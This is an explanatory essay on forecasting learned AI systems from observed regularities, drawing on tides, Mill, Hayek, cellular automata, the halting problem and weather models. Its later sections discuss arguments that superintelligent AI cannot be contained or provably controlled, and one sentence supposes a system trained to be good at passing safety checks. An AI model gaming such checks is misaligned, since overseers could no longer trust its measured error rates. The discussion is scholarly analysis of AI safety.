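# Predicting learned AI systems from observed regularities, without full causal knowledge

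## What it means to predict a system without knowing all its causes

Predicting a system from observed regularities means forecasting what it will do from stable patterns in its past behaviour, without a complete account of the parts that produce that behaviour. Most useful forecasting works this way. An insurer can price life insurance for a thousand people without knowing what any of them will die of. This kind of prediction matters for artificial intelligence because the leading AI systems are learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data or rewards rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Their developers cannot look up what a system will do in a given case, so they rely largely on how it and its predecessors have behaved. Philosophers of science have long asked how far such reliance can go and what makes it fail. Tide tables are a good first example because the method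 is simple and its failures are well understood.

### The tide table

A tide table lists the times and heights of high and low water at a port, months or years ahead. People predicted tides long before anyone could explain them. Walcott (2021), in a presentation from the tide office of the US ocean agency NOAA, traces the history back to the tidal bore of the Qiantang River in China in 1056, some six centuries before Newton's theory of gravity. The modern method treats the height of the water as a sum of simple waves:

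h(t) = h₀ + Σ Aᵢ cos(ωᵢt + pᵢ)

Here h₀ is the mean level. Each wave, which oceanographers call a constituent, has a frequency ωᵢ, an amplitude Aᵢ (half the distance from trough to crest) and a phase pᵢ, which determines when the wave peaks. The frequencies come from the motions of the earth, moon and sun, which have fixed periods that astronomers know precisely. This is why, as Ocean Motion's *Observing and Predicting Tides* explains, the astronomical part of the tide is so predictable. According to NOAA's *What are Harmonic Constituents?*, the amplitudes and phases can come only from measurements at the place itself. This takes at least 30 days of measurements, and a full year to observe directly all 37 constituents that the agency uses. Nobody derives the amplitudes and phases from the shape of the seabed. The coastal engineering manual *EM 1110-2-1100 (Part II)* describes the usual calculation,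 a least-squares fit, which means choosing the amplitudes and phases that bring the formula closest to the record.

With only two constituents, the formula produces the fortnightly cycle of large (spring) and small (neap) tides. The cycle follows from the two periods, so it needs no term of its own. The moon raises a wave with a period of 12.42 hours, half the time between one passage of the moon overhead and the next, and the sun raises one with a period of 12.00 hours. CIRPwiki's *Constituents 9419750* gives amplitudes of 0.716 metres for the lunar wave and 0.183 metres for the solar wave at the station in Crescent City, California. The lunar wave falls behind by 0.42 hours in every cycle, and the crests coincide again once it has fallen behind by a whole cycle, which takes 1/(1/12.00 − 1/12.42) hours, or about 14.8 days. When the crests coincide, the amplitudes add up to 0.90 metres. About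 a week later, the crests of one wave meet the troughs of the other, and the combined amplitude is only 0.53 metres. In between, it is √(A₁² + A₂² + 2A₁A₂ cos φ), where φ is the angle by which one wave lags the other.

A storm makes a tide table wrong for a day or two, because NOAA leaves storm surge out of its predictions and the water is higher than predicted until the storm passes. Dredging a harbour causes longer-lasting errors, because it changes the basin and the table's amplitudes and phases were fitted to the old one. Walcott reports that NOAA's predictions do not change much, and that when they do, the most frequent reason is a large dredging project. US Harbors' *The Difference Between Predicted and Observed Tide Heights* also lists inlets that open or close, land that sinks or rises, and changes in sea level since the reference period of 1983 to 2001, any of which can make the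 table err consistently in one direction. Correcting these errors requires new measurements, since more records from before the change would not help. NOAA updates its predictions every quarter, partly to replace stations where a neighbouring station now has more recent data.

A regularity is a stable relation between measurable quantities, found by observation or experiment. For example, high water comes about 50 minutes later each day, which anyone can find with a stick and a clock. An empirical law is a regularity stated precisely enough to give predictions, though its causes are unknown or only partly known. The fitted formula for Crescent City is one. Full causal knowledge would mean knowing every part of the system and how the parts together produce its behaviour. For a tide, this would include the depth of every channel and the friction of the bed. Nobody has this knowledge for any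 harbour. The tide formula rests on partial causal knowledge, since its frequencies have a causal explanation but its amplitudes, as the forecaster uses them, do not. A regularity's scope conditions are the circumstances in which it has been found to hold. For a tide table they include an unchanged harbour, though this condition is not printed in the table.

### Laplace, Mill and Hayek

The best-known statement of the opposite ideal comes from a man who spent years on the tides. The French mathematician Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814; English translation 1902), imagined an intelligence that knew, at one instant, every force in nature and the situation of everything in it, and that had unlimited power to calculate. For such an intelligence nothing would be uncertain, and the future would be as plain as the past. Laplace thought astronomy offered a feeble likeness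 of it. Edmond Halley had recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were one body and announced its return for the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated the disturbing pull of Jupiter and Saturn and put the comet's closest approach to the sun near the beginning of April 1759. Laplace says that observation bore this out. (The comet in fact rounded the sun on 13 March, a few weeks early, which was still a triumph.)

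But Laplace thought the human mind would always stay "infinitely removed" from this ideal. His work on tides illustrates what to do instead. Newton's theory assumed that the sea is at every instant in balance with the pull of the sun and moon. It implied that at Brest, at the new and full moons near the solstices, the evening tide should be about eight times as high as the morning tide, but the two are nearly equal. Laplace replaced the assumption with equations for moving water on a globe covered by sea, and his results came closer to the observed tides. But tides still differed greatly between neighbouring ports, and he could not learn all the local circumstances or solve the equations for an irregular seabed.

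In the same book that describes the all-knowing intelligence, Laplace gave up deriving the height of the tide at Brest and used a general principle instead. Once resistance has worn away the effects of how a motion began, the motion has the same periods as the forces that drive it. This gave him a formula with the right periods and a few free constants to account for local conditions. He compared it with about 6,000 observations taken at Brest in 1807 and the fifteen years after, and reported that the agreement was remarkably precise. Modern tide tables use nearly the same method.

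In *A System of Logic* (1843), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill used the tides as a model for sciences that can predict only approximately. He distinguished the greater causes of a phenomenon, which produce most of the effect and which people can measure, from minor causes, which are each slight and often impossible to observe. Someone who knows only the greater causes can make roughly correct predictions. Mill considered astronomy exact because it accounted even for the small effects of the planets on one another's motion, while meteorology could hardly predict at all. He placed the science of tides between them and thought the science of human nature could belong there too. Nobody can predict how one person will act throughout life, because nobody has all the data on that person's circumstances and history, and no two characters are exactly alike. But where conduct depends mainly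 on causes common to everyone, a statement that is only probable of a person picked at random becomes practically certain of a large population.

Mill placed a severe restriction on predicting from statistics. For him, an empirical law is a uniformity that holds in every case within the limits of observation but gives no assurance outside them. Where such a law rests on observation alone, he saw "no safety" in carrying it far outside the times, places and circumstances of the original observations. His example was the common opinion that the old are cautious and the young impetuous. This is mostly true, but age is not the cause. Old people have usually seen or suffered more harm from incautious behaviour, and an old man who has met with no more danger than most young men will be just as incautious as they are. Someone who knows the cause can therefore tell beforehand that the correlation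 will fail for the sheltered old man, while someone who knows only the correlation will be wrong about him without warning.

Mill's case for seeking causes is therefore mainly about the limits within which a prediction holds. Inside the observed range, an empirical law may predict as well as a causal one. Mill counted the local laws of the tides among the empirical laws not yet explained, and dredging a harbour is the sort of change in circumstances he had in mind. His rule is hard to apply because no two situations are identical, so every prediction applies a law at least slightly outside the circumstances in which people found it. Whether the law still holds depends on which differences matter, and without knowing the causes, one can learn that only by trial.

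In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1974) argued that economists can predict patterns, meaning the general features of the order that will form in a market, but seldom a particular event such as the price of one good. He drew on the mathematician Warren Weaver's distinction between unorganised and organised complexity. In a system of unorganised complexity, such as a gas, statistics on how often molecules have various speeds can replace facts about each molecule. In a market, which has organised complexity, the outcome also depends on how the particular elements connect with each other. Statistics cannot replace information about those elements, and no observer can collect all of it. Hayek compared economists to a spectator at a ball game between players of about equal skill. The spectator could probably predict the result from the state of every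 player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at each moment, but nobody can get those facts. A spectator who knows the rules of various games will still soon see which one is being played and what kinds of moves to expect.

A pattern prediction can be tested if it rules something out, because the excluded event would count against the theory if it occurred. The test is not conclusive, since a defender can blame any failure on an unobserved circumstance, and on Hayek's account there are always some. In *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, the philosopher Scott Scheall identifies another possible excuse. Hayek stressed the shortage of data, but Scheall points out that the theory may also lack variables or connections, so that even complete data would not give the right forecast. He argues that this problem is not unique to pattern predictions, since no science meets the standard of conclusive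 refutation. Someone determined to believe that all swans are white can always dismiss a sighting of a black one by claiming that the Australian climate distorts birdwatchers' eyesight. *Hayek's The Theory of Complex Phenomena*, an introduction to a reprint of an earlier essay by Hayek, adds that researchers can often turn a pattern into a number, such as the boundary at which a system passes from ordered to chaotic behaviour, and then test the number in the usual way.

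The reply is sound in many cases, but the forecaster still has to say beforehand what would count as failure. Otherwise, a pattern prediction is hard to tell from no prediction at all. Hayek did some of this in the lecture when he said that his account of unemployment would be false if wages rose generally under a constant supply of money and unemployment did not follow.

### Known equations and complex behaviour

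Hayek thought the hard part of prediction was gathering the facts. He expected modern computers to turn those facts into predictions without much trouble. Neural networks, the systems behind nearly all current AI, cast doubt on that expectation, because the facts about them are available but their behavior is still hard to predict.

A neural network is a long formula that turns an input, such as text coded as numbers, into an output through many simple steps. The output also depends on adjustable numbers called weights or parameters, of which there may be millions to trillions. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them in repeated cycles. In each cycle, the network computes outputs for some examples, and a measure called the loss gives the distance between those outputs and the desired ones. The training program then uses calculus to find the gradient of the loss, which is the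 direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest, and moves all the weights a small step in the opposite direction. In symbols, θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)), where θ(t) stands for all the weights at step t, L for the loss, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. After a great many cycles, the loss is low and the weights have values that nobody chose.

Developers train a language model in stages and do not program its answer to any particular question. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous body of text. It then continues text well but does not reliably do what a user asks, so developers train it further. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) describes this further training, which starts with examples of instructions and good responses. Reinforcement learning then makes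 the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that human evaluators prefer.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026) that very little of the training process is hidden. The network's architecture, the data, the task as the loss expresses it, and the rule for updating the weights are all explicit. Students of most complex systems have to infer the governing equations from observation, but here the equations are written in the code, and a researcher can record every weight, gradient and intermediate value. They argue that the obstacle to a theory is complexity rather than opacity. The ingredients interact nonlinearly and involve a vast number of quantities at once, and small choices in the set-up can change the course of training. They nonetheless expect a theory to emerge and to deal mostly in coarse aggregate statistics,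 much as the physics of gases describes a gas without tracking each molecule. Describing a system by fewer, larger-scale quantities and dropping the detail is called coarse-graining.

A system can be hard to predict even when all its equations are known. Anyone who has a network's weights can run it to find its output for a given input, but this produces the output rather than forecasting it, and reveals little about the millions of inputs nobody has tried. A forecast needs a shortcut, a way to predict what the network will do without running it. For some systems there may be no shortcut to the details, a property known as computational irreducibility. The shortcuts people do find tend to work at a coarser level, such as a formula for the average error or, for an AI agent, a guess at the goal it pursues.

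The argument about opacity needs two qualifications. First, it holds only for people with access to the system. Companies commonly keep the weights and training data of their leading models private, so outside researchers face hidden parts as well as complexity. Second, no one knows everything that determines a network's output. Simon and colleagues treat the training data as samples from an unknown distribution, and the equations don't include the questions users will ask next year, though the output depends on them as the height of the water depends on the wind.

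Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a similar view of the difficulty and is more cautious about the regularities found so far. Since theory can seldom predict what a network will do, researchers look for stable patterns by experiment, and these typically hold only in closely related settings. Few laws in deep learning apply as widely as the law of gravity, which holds both at the earth's surface and for the moon's orbit. Nguyen names scaling laws, the formulas that give a model's loss from its size, data and computing power, as one of the exceptions. The known laws of neural networks are therefore mostly empirical laws in Mill's sense, subject to Mill's restriction, even though the networks' underlying equations are known.

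### What counts as a successful prediction

A formula can fit past data closely and still predict badly. The tide formula with 37 constituents has 75 free constants: 37 amplitudes, 37 phases and a mean level. Fitted to three days of hourly readings, it could match them almost perfectly, but its forecast for the following month would be worthless. A prediction therefore has to be made in advance, or at least put to a held-out test, a check against data that played no part in making it. Predicting in advance is a somewhat stronger test. Data held back from an old record come from the same conditions as the rest of that record, so they can show that a formula has too many constants but not whether it would still work after the harbour changed.

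The forecaster should also state an error and beat a simple baseline. Suppose the water at Crescent City moved only with the lunar and solar waves given above. Always predicting the mean level would give a root-mean-square error (the usual measure of typical error) of about 52 centimetres. Using the lunar wave alone would reduce that to about 13 centimetres, so the lunar wave is worth knowing. On a coast where the tide rises and falls by only a few centimetres, a method with an error of 13 centimetres would be worse than always predicting the mean level.

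Zhou and colleagues give a formal account of predictability in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which has a journal version from 2026. They do not require anyone to predict everything that an AI system produces, since people often use such systems precisely for outputs they could not have come up with themselves. Instead they choose a validity indicator V, a measurable outcome such as whether an answer is correct or whether a car arrives safely. The unpredictability of V is then

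Q = min E[S(p̂(V | H), v)], with the minimum taken over all p̂ in F_b

F_b is a family of prediction methods that fit within a budget b of data, computing power, time or other resources. Each method p̂ assigns probabilities to the possible values of V, given H, the history of the systems, users and tasks involved and their outcomes. The scoring rule S compares those probabilities with the value v that occurs, and a lower score is better. E is the average over situations, so Q is the average score of the best method within the budget. The scoring rule should be proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probabilities. For an outcome that either happens or does not, S can be the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

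Zhou and colleagues illustrate the definition with six imaginary self-driving cars, all with the same average performance of 62.5%. One car's performance depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, and a simple curve using only that variable predicts it well. Predicting the performance of two others requires both the windingness of the road and the density of the fog. For another two, even both variables together don't help much. A passenger would have good reason to prefer the cars whose failures are foreseeable, but couldn't identify them from average performance alone.

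Some unpredictability remains no matter what resources a forecaster has. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time and nothing more can be known about each throw, the best forecast is 70%, and its expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A forecaster who always said 50% would score 0.25. Perfect knowledge of the coin therefore improves the score by 0.04, so a score means little without both a baseline and some idea of the best attainable result. At the other extreme, if a system is deterministic and the family F contains every computable function, Q falls to zero. This is Laplace's intelligence in modern notation, and *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* concedes that finding the perfect predictor would be intractable in practice. On this account, predictability depends on both the system and the set of methods used to predict it, so an unchanged phenomenon can look unpredictable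 until somebody thinks of a better method.

A system with a low Q can still perform badly. A car that crashes on every trip, for example, is perfectly predictable. Zhou and colleagues therefore want high validity along with low unpredictability. They define a validity envelope as the largest part of the range of situations in which expected validity is at least ω and prediction loss is at most σ. A car that fails only on winding roads can be useful because its owner can avoid them. They also distinguish anticipative predictions, made before the system runs, from reactive ones, which use its output. A filter that inspects a chatbot's answer before the user sees it is reactive, and its task is easier. But a reactive prediction may come too late if an agent has already sent the money or deleted the file.

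Mill's restriction also applies to Q, because Q is an average over some distribution of situations and we can estimate it only from situations that have already occurred. If the system later encounters different kinds of situations, which researchers call distribution shift, even a low earlier estimate guarantees nothing about them. A harbour authority knows when it has dredged the channel, but Nguyen notes that there is no generally reliable way to tell when a neural network's input lies outside the distribution of its training data.

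## Cellular automata: known rules, unpredictable detail, predictable outline

A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells whose values change together, step by step, according to one fixed rule. People who know how a system works can usually predict it, but nobody can forecast the detail of some of the simplest automata without running them. This is true even though the rule fits on one line, there is no noise, and an observer can know the starting row exactly. The obstacle is therefore not missing facts, which Hayek thought limited economists to pattern predictions.

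### Rule tables and Wolfram's four classes

In an elementary cellular automaton, the cells form a line and each holds a 0 or a 1. A cell's next value depends only on its present value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations, so a rule is a table of eight entries, and there are 2⁸ = 256 such tables. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who surveyed them in the 1980s, numbered each rule by reading its eight outputs as a binary number. Rule 146 has this table, since 10010010 is 146 in binary:

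| Left, centre and right cell | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next value of the centre cell | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A 1 stays a 1 only if both its neighbours are 1, and a 0 becomes a 1 only if exactly one neighbour is 1.

Wolfram sorted the rules into four classes by the patterns they produce. Rules in class 1 reach a steady state from any starting row, and those in class 2 end in periodic or nested patterns. Class 3 patterns look random. In class 4, small structures travel across a regular background and collide in complicated ways. Researchers have no agreed procedure for assigning a rule to its class, so some assignments are matters of judgement.

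For a rule in class 1 or 2, a few steps are enough to work out the long-term behaviour. Rule 128, for example, makes a cell 1 only when the cell and both its neighbours were 1. A cell is therefore 1 after t steps only if it and the t cells on either side were all 1 at the start, so one can read its state after a million steps from the starting row. Wolfram conjectured that most rules in classes 3 and 4 have no such shortcut, so finding the row after a million steps would take a million steps of computation or an equivalent amount of work. He called this computational irreducibility and suggested that it explains why complex systems in nature are so hard to model.

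Irreducibility is difficult to prove. In the early 2000s, the only elementary rule known to be irreducible was rule 110, which is in class 4. Rule 110 is universal, meaning that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation that a computer can, so a general shortcut for it would also be a shortcut for all computation.

### Coarse-graining rule 146

In *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems* (2004), the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld objected that Wolfram's pessimism assumes that forecasters want every detail. Physicists usually want much less, so Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for rules that govern a blurred version of the row.

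Their procedure cuts the row into groups of N cells and uses some function P to replace each group with a single symbol, which loses information. It then looks for a rule B that governs the coarse row. The requirement is

P(Aᴺ(x)) = B(P(x)) for every starting row x

where A is the original rule and Aᴺ means N steps of it. Running the automaton for N steps and then coarsening the result must give the same row as coarsening first and then running B for one step. If this holds for one step of B, it holds for any number of steps, so someone who cares only about the coarse row can forget the original. The attempt fails if P gives two groups the same symbol and the difference between them later shows up in the coarse row. The only remedy then is to try another P or another N.

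Rule 146 belongs to class 3. Israeli and Goldenfeld took N = 3 and chose the P that turns 111 into 1 and the other seven groups into 0. The coarse rule B was then rule 128, from class 1. The following table starts from nine 1s, with 0s everywhere else, and follows the middle fifteen cells for six steps:

| Step | Rule 146, in groups of three | Coarse row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 111 111 111 000 | 0 1 1 1 0 |
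| 1 | 001 011 111 110 100 | |
| 2 | 010 001 111 100 010 | |
| 3 | 101 010 111 010 101 | 0 0 1 0 0 |
| 4 | 000 000 010 000 000 | |
| 5 | 100 000 101 000 001 | |
| 6 | 010 001 000 100 010 | 0 0 0 0 0 |

Rule 128 turns 01110 into 00100 and then into 00000, exactly as in the last column.

The same thing happens from any starting row, which one can check by hand. Under rule 146, a 1 comes only from 111, 100 or 001. Three 1s side by side must therefore come from three overlapping combinations of these kinds. If the first is 001, the next begins with 01, and no combination beginning with 01 gives a 1. If the first is 100, the next has to be 001, which fails for the same reason. All three must therefore be 111. So a run of three 1s can come only from a run of five, five only from seven, and seven only from nine. After three steps, a group is 111 exactly when it and both neighbouring groups were 111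 at the start, which is rule 128 with groups in place of cells.

This gives a shortcut. A group will be 111 after k steps only if the 3 + 2k cells centred on it all start as 1s. For a million steps that is 2,000,003 cells, and if any of them starts as 0, the group will not be 111.

The coarse rule is exact, but it predicts noticeably better than always guessing 0 only when the row starts with long runs of 1s. In a random row, where each cell is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a run of fifteen 1s is centred on only one group in 32,768. A forecaster who knew nothing about rule 128 and predicted 0 for every group after six steps would therefore be wrong only about that often.

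The information that P discards affects the future at the fine scale. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), Israeli and Goldenfeld replaced one three-cell group with another that P also turns into 0. The difference between the original and altered histories of rule 146 spread without limit in space and time, while their coarse versions stayed identical. They also found that some pairs of six-cell groups lead to the same future after a few steps, so merging them loses nothing of lasting importance. These mergers only reduce the 64 possible groups to 62 symbols. To get from a class 3 rule to a class 1 rule, they had to drop details that matter at the fine scale.

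### How many rules have a coarse description

Israeli and Goldenfeld tried all 256 elementary rules and found a coarse description for 240 of them, including examples from all four classes. Among the elementary rules, coarse-graining never turned a simple rule into a more complex one. The other 16 were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and the versions of them made by swapping left and right, 0 and 1, or both. Rules 30, 45 and 106 are in class 3, but rule 154 is in class 2, so a search for a coarse rule can fail even when the patterns are regular.

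Israeli and Goldenfeld did not know whether the 16 rules have no coarse description or whether their search was too small, though they suspected the search. There are 2^(2^N) − 2 ways to turn groups of N cells into 0s and 1s, leaving out the two that give every group the same symbol. That is 65,534 for groups of four, where they had to stop trying every possibility, and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for groups of seven. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, reached groups of seven on an ordinary laptop. Their program chooses P one group at a time and abandons a partial choice as soon as it breaks the condition. They found 56 new cases in which one elementary rule coarse-grains to another, all with groups of five or six. How to prove that no more exist remained an open question.

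We also have a general reason to expect coarse descriptions at large scales. A table for groups of N cells has 2^(3N) entries, but the eight entries of the original rule determine them all, so the table is highly structured. This structure makes the condition easier to satisfy. In computer experiments on thousands of rules, Israeli and Goldenfeld found that the more structured a table was, the more likely it was to have a coarse description, with the probability approaching one. They did not prove this, and a coarse description may exist without being useful.

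### Which coarse descriptions are worth having

Rule 110 is irreducible, yet it has a perfectly predictable but useless coarse description. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in fives and coarse-grained it to rule 0, under which every cell becomes 0 after one step. Their projection P maps the group 01010 to 1 and the other 31 groups to 0. This works because rule 110 never produces 01010. Under rule 110, the pattern 010 comes only from the five cells 11100. Since 01010 contains two overlapping copies of 010, producing it would require the same two cells to be both 00 and 11.

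So we can predict with certainty that 01010 will never appear after the starting row. This is a true forecast about an irreducible system, but we learn almost nothing from it about what rule 110 will do. Israeli and Goldenfeld acknowledged that it might look trivial, because any irreversible system has some states that it cannot reach again. They found a better example in Albert and Culik's 14-symbol universal automaton, which leaves some entries of its rule table open. When Israeli and Goldenfeld set these entries to leave the cell unchanged, a coarse version with four symbols tracked three kinds of lasting structure and left out everything more complicated.

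Rule 184, a simple model of single-lane traffic, has a coarse description that people might find useful. Each 1 is a car, which moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. Grouping the cells in pairs and counting the cars in each gives three symbols, which correspond roughly to empty road, flowing traffic and a jam. These symbols follow their own rule, so a forecaster can predict the jams without tracking individual cars.

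Israeli and Goldenfeld concluded that the choice of coarse description is partly objective, because the system determines which descriptions work, and partly subjective, because the observer chooses among them. The descriptions that work may not include one that answers the forecaster's question. According to *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, questions about AI range in scale from a single query to a single system up to the capabilities of the whole field several years ahead. Researchers can forecast a language model's average loss, which is a coarse quantity, but few users care about it for its own sake.

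Israeli and Goldenfeld's 2004 paper gives another example, in which each cell holds a letter and a digit. The letters follow rule 110 and the digits follow rule 128. The system as a whole is irreducible, but the digits are easy to predict. This bears on claims about AI because it means that a proof that a system is irreducible doesn't show that a particular feature of it is unpredictable. That also requires showing that the feature depends on the irreducible part.

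### The halting problem

No general method can answer certain questions about universal systems, however much computing time is available. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop when run on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure answers this correctly for every program. If one existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes physicist Cristopher Moore's physical version, an idealised pinball machine in which the bumpers make the ball's path carry out a computation that ends when the ball leaves the box. No general method can determine whether the ball will ever leave, even if the position of every bumper is known.

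*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the halting problem to argue that nobody can guarantee the containment of an AI far more intelligent than any human. Suppose a procedure Harm(R, D) could determine, for every program R and input D, whether running R on D will harm people. Now take a program that runs some computation T on an input I and, if T halts, does something harmful. This program causes harm exactly when T halts, so Harm would solve the halting problem, which no procedure can do. To apply the proof to a superintelligent machine, the paper assumes that the machine can run any program and that its input may be as complex as the state of the world.

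The proof shows that no method works for all programs, but a particular program can still be predictable. CSER, a research centre on existential risk, compares this with mathematics in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021): no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. Engineers could also design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on whether anyone can predict advanced AI, add that people build reliable calculators even though no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will behave like a calculator.

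Alfonseca and colleagues also rely on Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result from halting to other properties of what programs compute. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes this step. He finds that the theorem does not in general prove that it is impossible to decide whether an arbitrary machine has a trait such as being contained or moral.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum nevertheless think the argument has some force. They put the burden of proof on those who call a system safe, and they note that language models can simulate any program if they have enough external memory. But a system that can run any program won't necessarily run arbitrary ones. A person with pencil and paper could also simulate any program, as CSER points out, but we don't usually call people unpredictable in principle, because they have reasons for the procedures they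 choose to follow.

Time limits weaken the argument further. Whether a program will stop within a million steps is always decidable, since one can run it for that many steps. An AI system that has to answer within a fixed number of steps therefore poses no halting problem. Forecasting its answer may still take as much computation as producing it, so irreducibility remains a possible obstacle.

The halting argument does not rule out coarse or probabilistic prediction. Alfonseca and colleagues say that approximate methods might bring the error rate arbitrarily close to zero, though not to zero. They also observe that people run billions of programs every day without proof that the programs are safe, and are confident for practical purposes. They doubt that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligent machine. Caution is warranted because researchers could infer little from an error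 rate measured on ordinary software about a system that training had made good at passing the check.

### Predicting one's own decisions

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wanted an argument that applies to particular systems and does not depend on what every possible program might do. They start from deliberation, in which an agent weighs reasons for and against an action and so arrives at a decision. In outline, the argument is:

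1. No intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty before it has deliberated.
2. If there were an algorithm for predicting whether a sufficiently intelligent agent will act safely, the agent could use it to predict with certainty the results of its own deliberations about such actions.
3. Therefore no such algorithm can exist.

The second premise depends on two assumptions: that a safety predictor must be simpler than the agent it is meant for, and that a sufficiently intelligent agent can use any method much simpler than itself. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have no proof of the first premise, but they find it intuitively plausible that there is no way to reach the result of weighing reasons without weighing them, which amounts to saying that deliberation is irreducible. Irreducibility is compatible with determinism. Someone who knew enough about a person's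 brain might predict whether that person will choose pasta or ratatouille, but the calculation would take far more work than the choice itself.

Cellular automata suggest a weakness in the first premise. Rule 110 is irreducible as a whole, but one can know in advance that it will never produce 01010. Similarly, if a chess program chooses from a list of legal moves, anyone who has read its code knows before it starts searching that its move will be legal. The first premise therefore has to apply specifically to whether the agent's action will be safe. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could reply that safety, unlike legality in chess, depends on the reasons the agent is weighing. This may well be true of many agents, but it doesn't follow from the general claim about deliberation.

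They accept that the argument does not rule out probabilistic prediction. Ruling that out would require the premise that no intelligent system can predict its own decisions even with high probability, which is plainly false of people. Most of us can say with some confidence, without thinking it over, that we will not have ice cream for dinner. So the argument, if sound, would rule out proofs that an advanced AI is safe, but not forecasts that it probably is.

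Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still object to relying on such forecasts. When human extinction is among the possible outcomes, they want a provable limit on the forecast's error, and they know of no method that provides one for systems likely to be generally intelligent. The demand is reasonable, because an error known only from past measurements, like that of a tide table, is a poor basis for accepting a risk of extinction. But the lack of a provable limit does not show that the forecast will be wrong.

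Their other objection uses Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 good regulator theorem. On their reading, anything that controls a system subject to random disturbances must have the same structure as that system. A controller for an advanced AI would then be at least as complex as the AI, and perhaps just as hard to predict. But controlling a system is a different task from forecasting one feature of it. Rule 128 always correctly predicts whether groups of three cells in rule 146 will be all 1s, although it is much simpler than rule 146 and reproduces almost none of its detail. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call the theorem only a good initial case against probabilistic prediction and say that it needs further discussion.

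### Outcomes that nobody can list

A probabilistic forecast normally starts from a list of possible outcomes. For a die the list has six entries, and for a row of fifteen cells it has 2¹⁵ = 32,768. The automaton's next row will be on the list, however hard it is to predict. Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, distinguish such unpredictable processes from unprestatable ones, in which the set of possibilities changes in ways that nobody can predict. Their examples are the evolution of living things and some human art. Feathers, for example, probably served for warmth or display before any animal used them to fly, and someone who saw the first feathers would have had little reason to list flight among their uses.

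Roli and colleagues argue that current AI systems are to some extent unpredictable but not unprestatable (their possible behaviors can be stated in advance), and that this limits what they can do and which uses they suit. In one sense, the possible outputs of a language model can clearly be stated in advance, because it chooses each token from a fixed vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, and a simple program could in principle list them all.

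But the same is true of human writing. There are only finitely many strings of letters up to a given length, and every English novel within that length is one of them, so a list of strings cannot be what separates AI output from human art. The difference would have to lie in what kinds of things the strings are. A list of all possible texts includes the first example of every future literary genre and every future method of fraud, but nobody reading the list today would recognise them as such. It is much harder to decide whether an AI system can produce a new kind of thing in this sense than whether its output is on a list. Even if it can't, an AI agent acts in an economy and a culture whose possibilities nobody can list, so its effects may be impossible to list in advance even if its outputs are not.

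If AI were unprestatable, meaning that nobody could list all its possible outcomes in advance, forecasters could not give a separate probability to an outcome that nobody had thought of. They could still forecast the answer to a coarse question that covers every outcome, foreseen or not. For example, an insurer can cover any loss above a million pounds without listing the possible causes, and can estimate the chance of such a loss from past claims. The estimate may fail if new causes become common, and if a new kind of harm costs nobody any money, it will not appear in the insurer's records.

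## Weather: forecasts from physical equations and forecasts from past records

Weather forecasters know the equations of the atmosphere well, but they can't measure its present state exactly, as an observer can with the starting row of a cellular automaton. Small errors in the starting state grow until they ruin the forecast. Forecasters now predict the same quantities both from physical equations and with neural networks trained on decades of past weather, which allows a direct comparison of the two methods.

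### How the two kinds of forecast work

A physics-based forecast starts from an estimate of the whole atmosphere at one moment. Forecasting centres make this estimate through data assimilation, which corrects the previous short forecast with new readings from satellites, aircraft and ground stations. A supercomputer then divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses the equations of fluid motion and heat to calculate how it changes, a few minutes of weather at a time. Processes smaller than a grid cell, such as individual clouds, enter only through approximate formulas, so even a physics-based forecast does not rest on full causal knowledge. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls these formulas the leading source of structural uncertainty in such models.

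A learned weather model replaces the equations with a neural network N:

x(t + Δt) = N(x(t))

Here x(t) is the state of the atmosphere at time t, and the step Δt is usually between 6 and 24 hours. The network learns from past states of the atmosphere, each paired with the state that followed. To forecast ten days ahead, it repeatedly takes its own output as the next input. According to *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025), this takes minutes, while the leading physics-based models take hours on a supercomputer.

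Neural networks that forecast the weather from past records are not given the laws of motion or the conservation of energy. In KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist and former adviser to the US National Hurricane Center, says forecasters don't know why these models get a forecast right or wrong.

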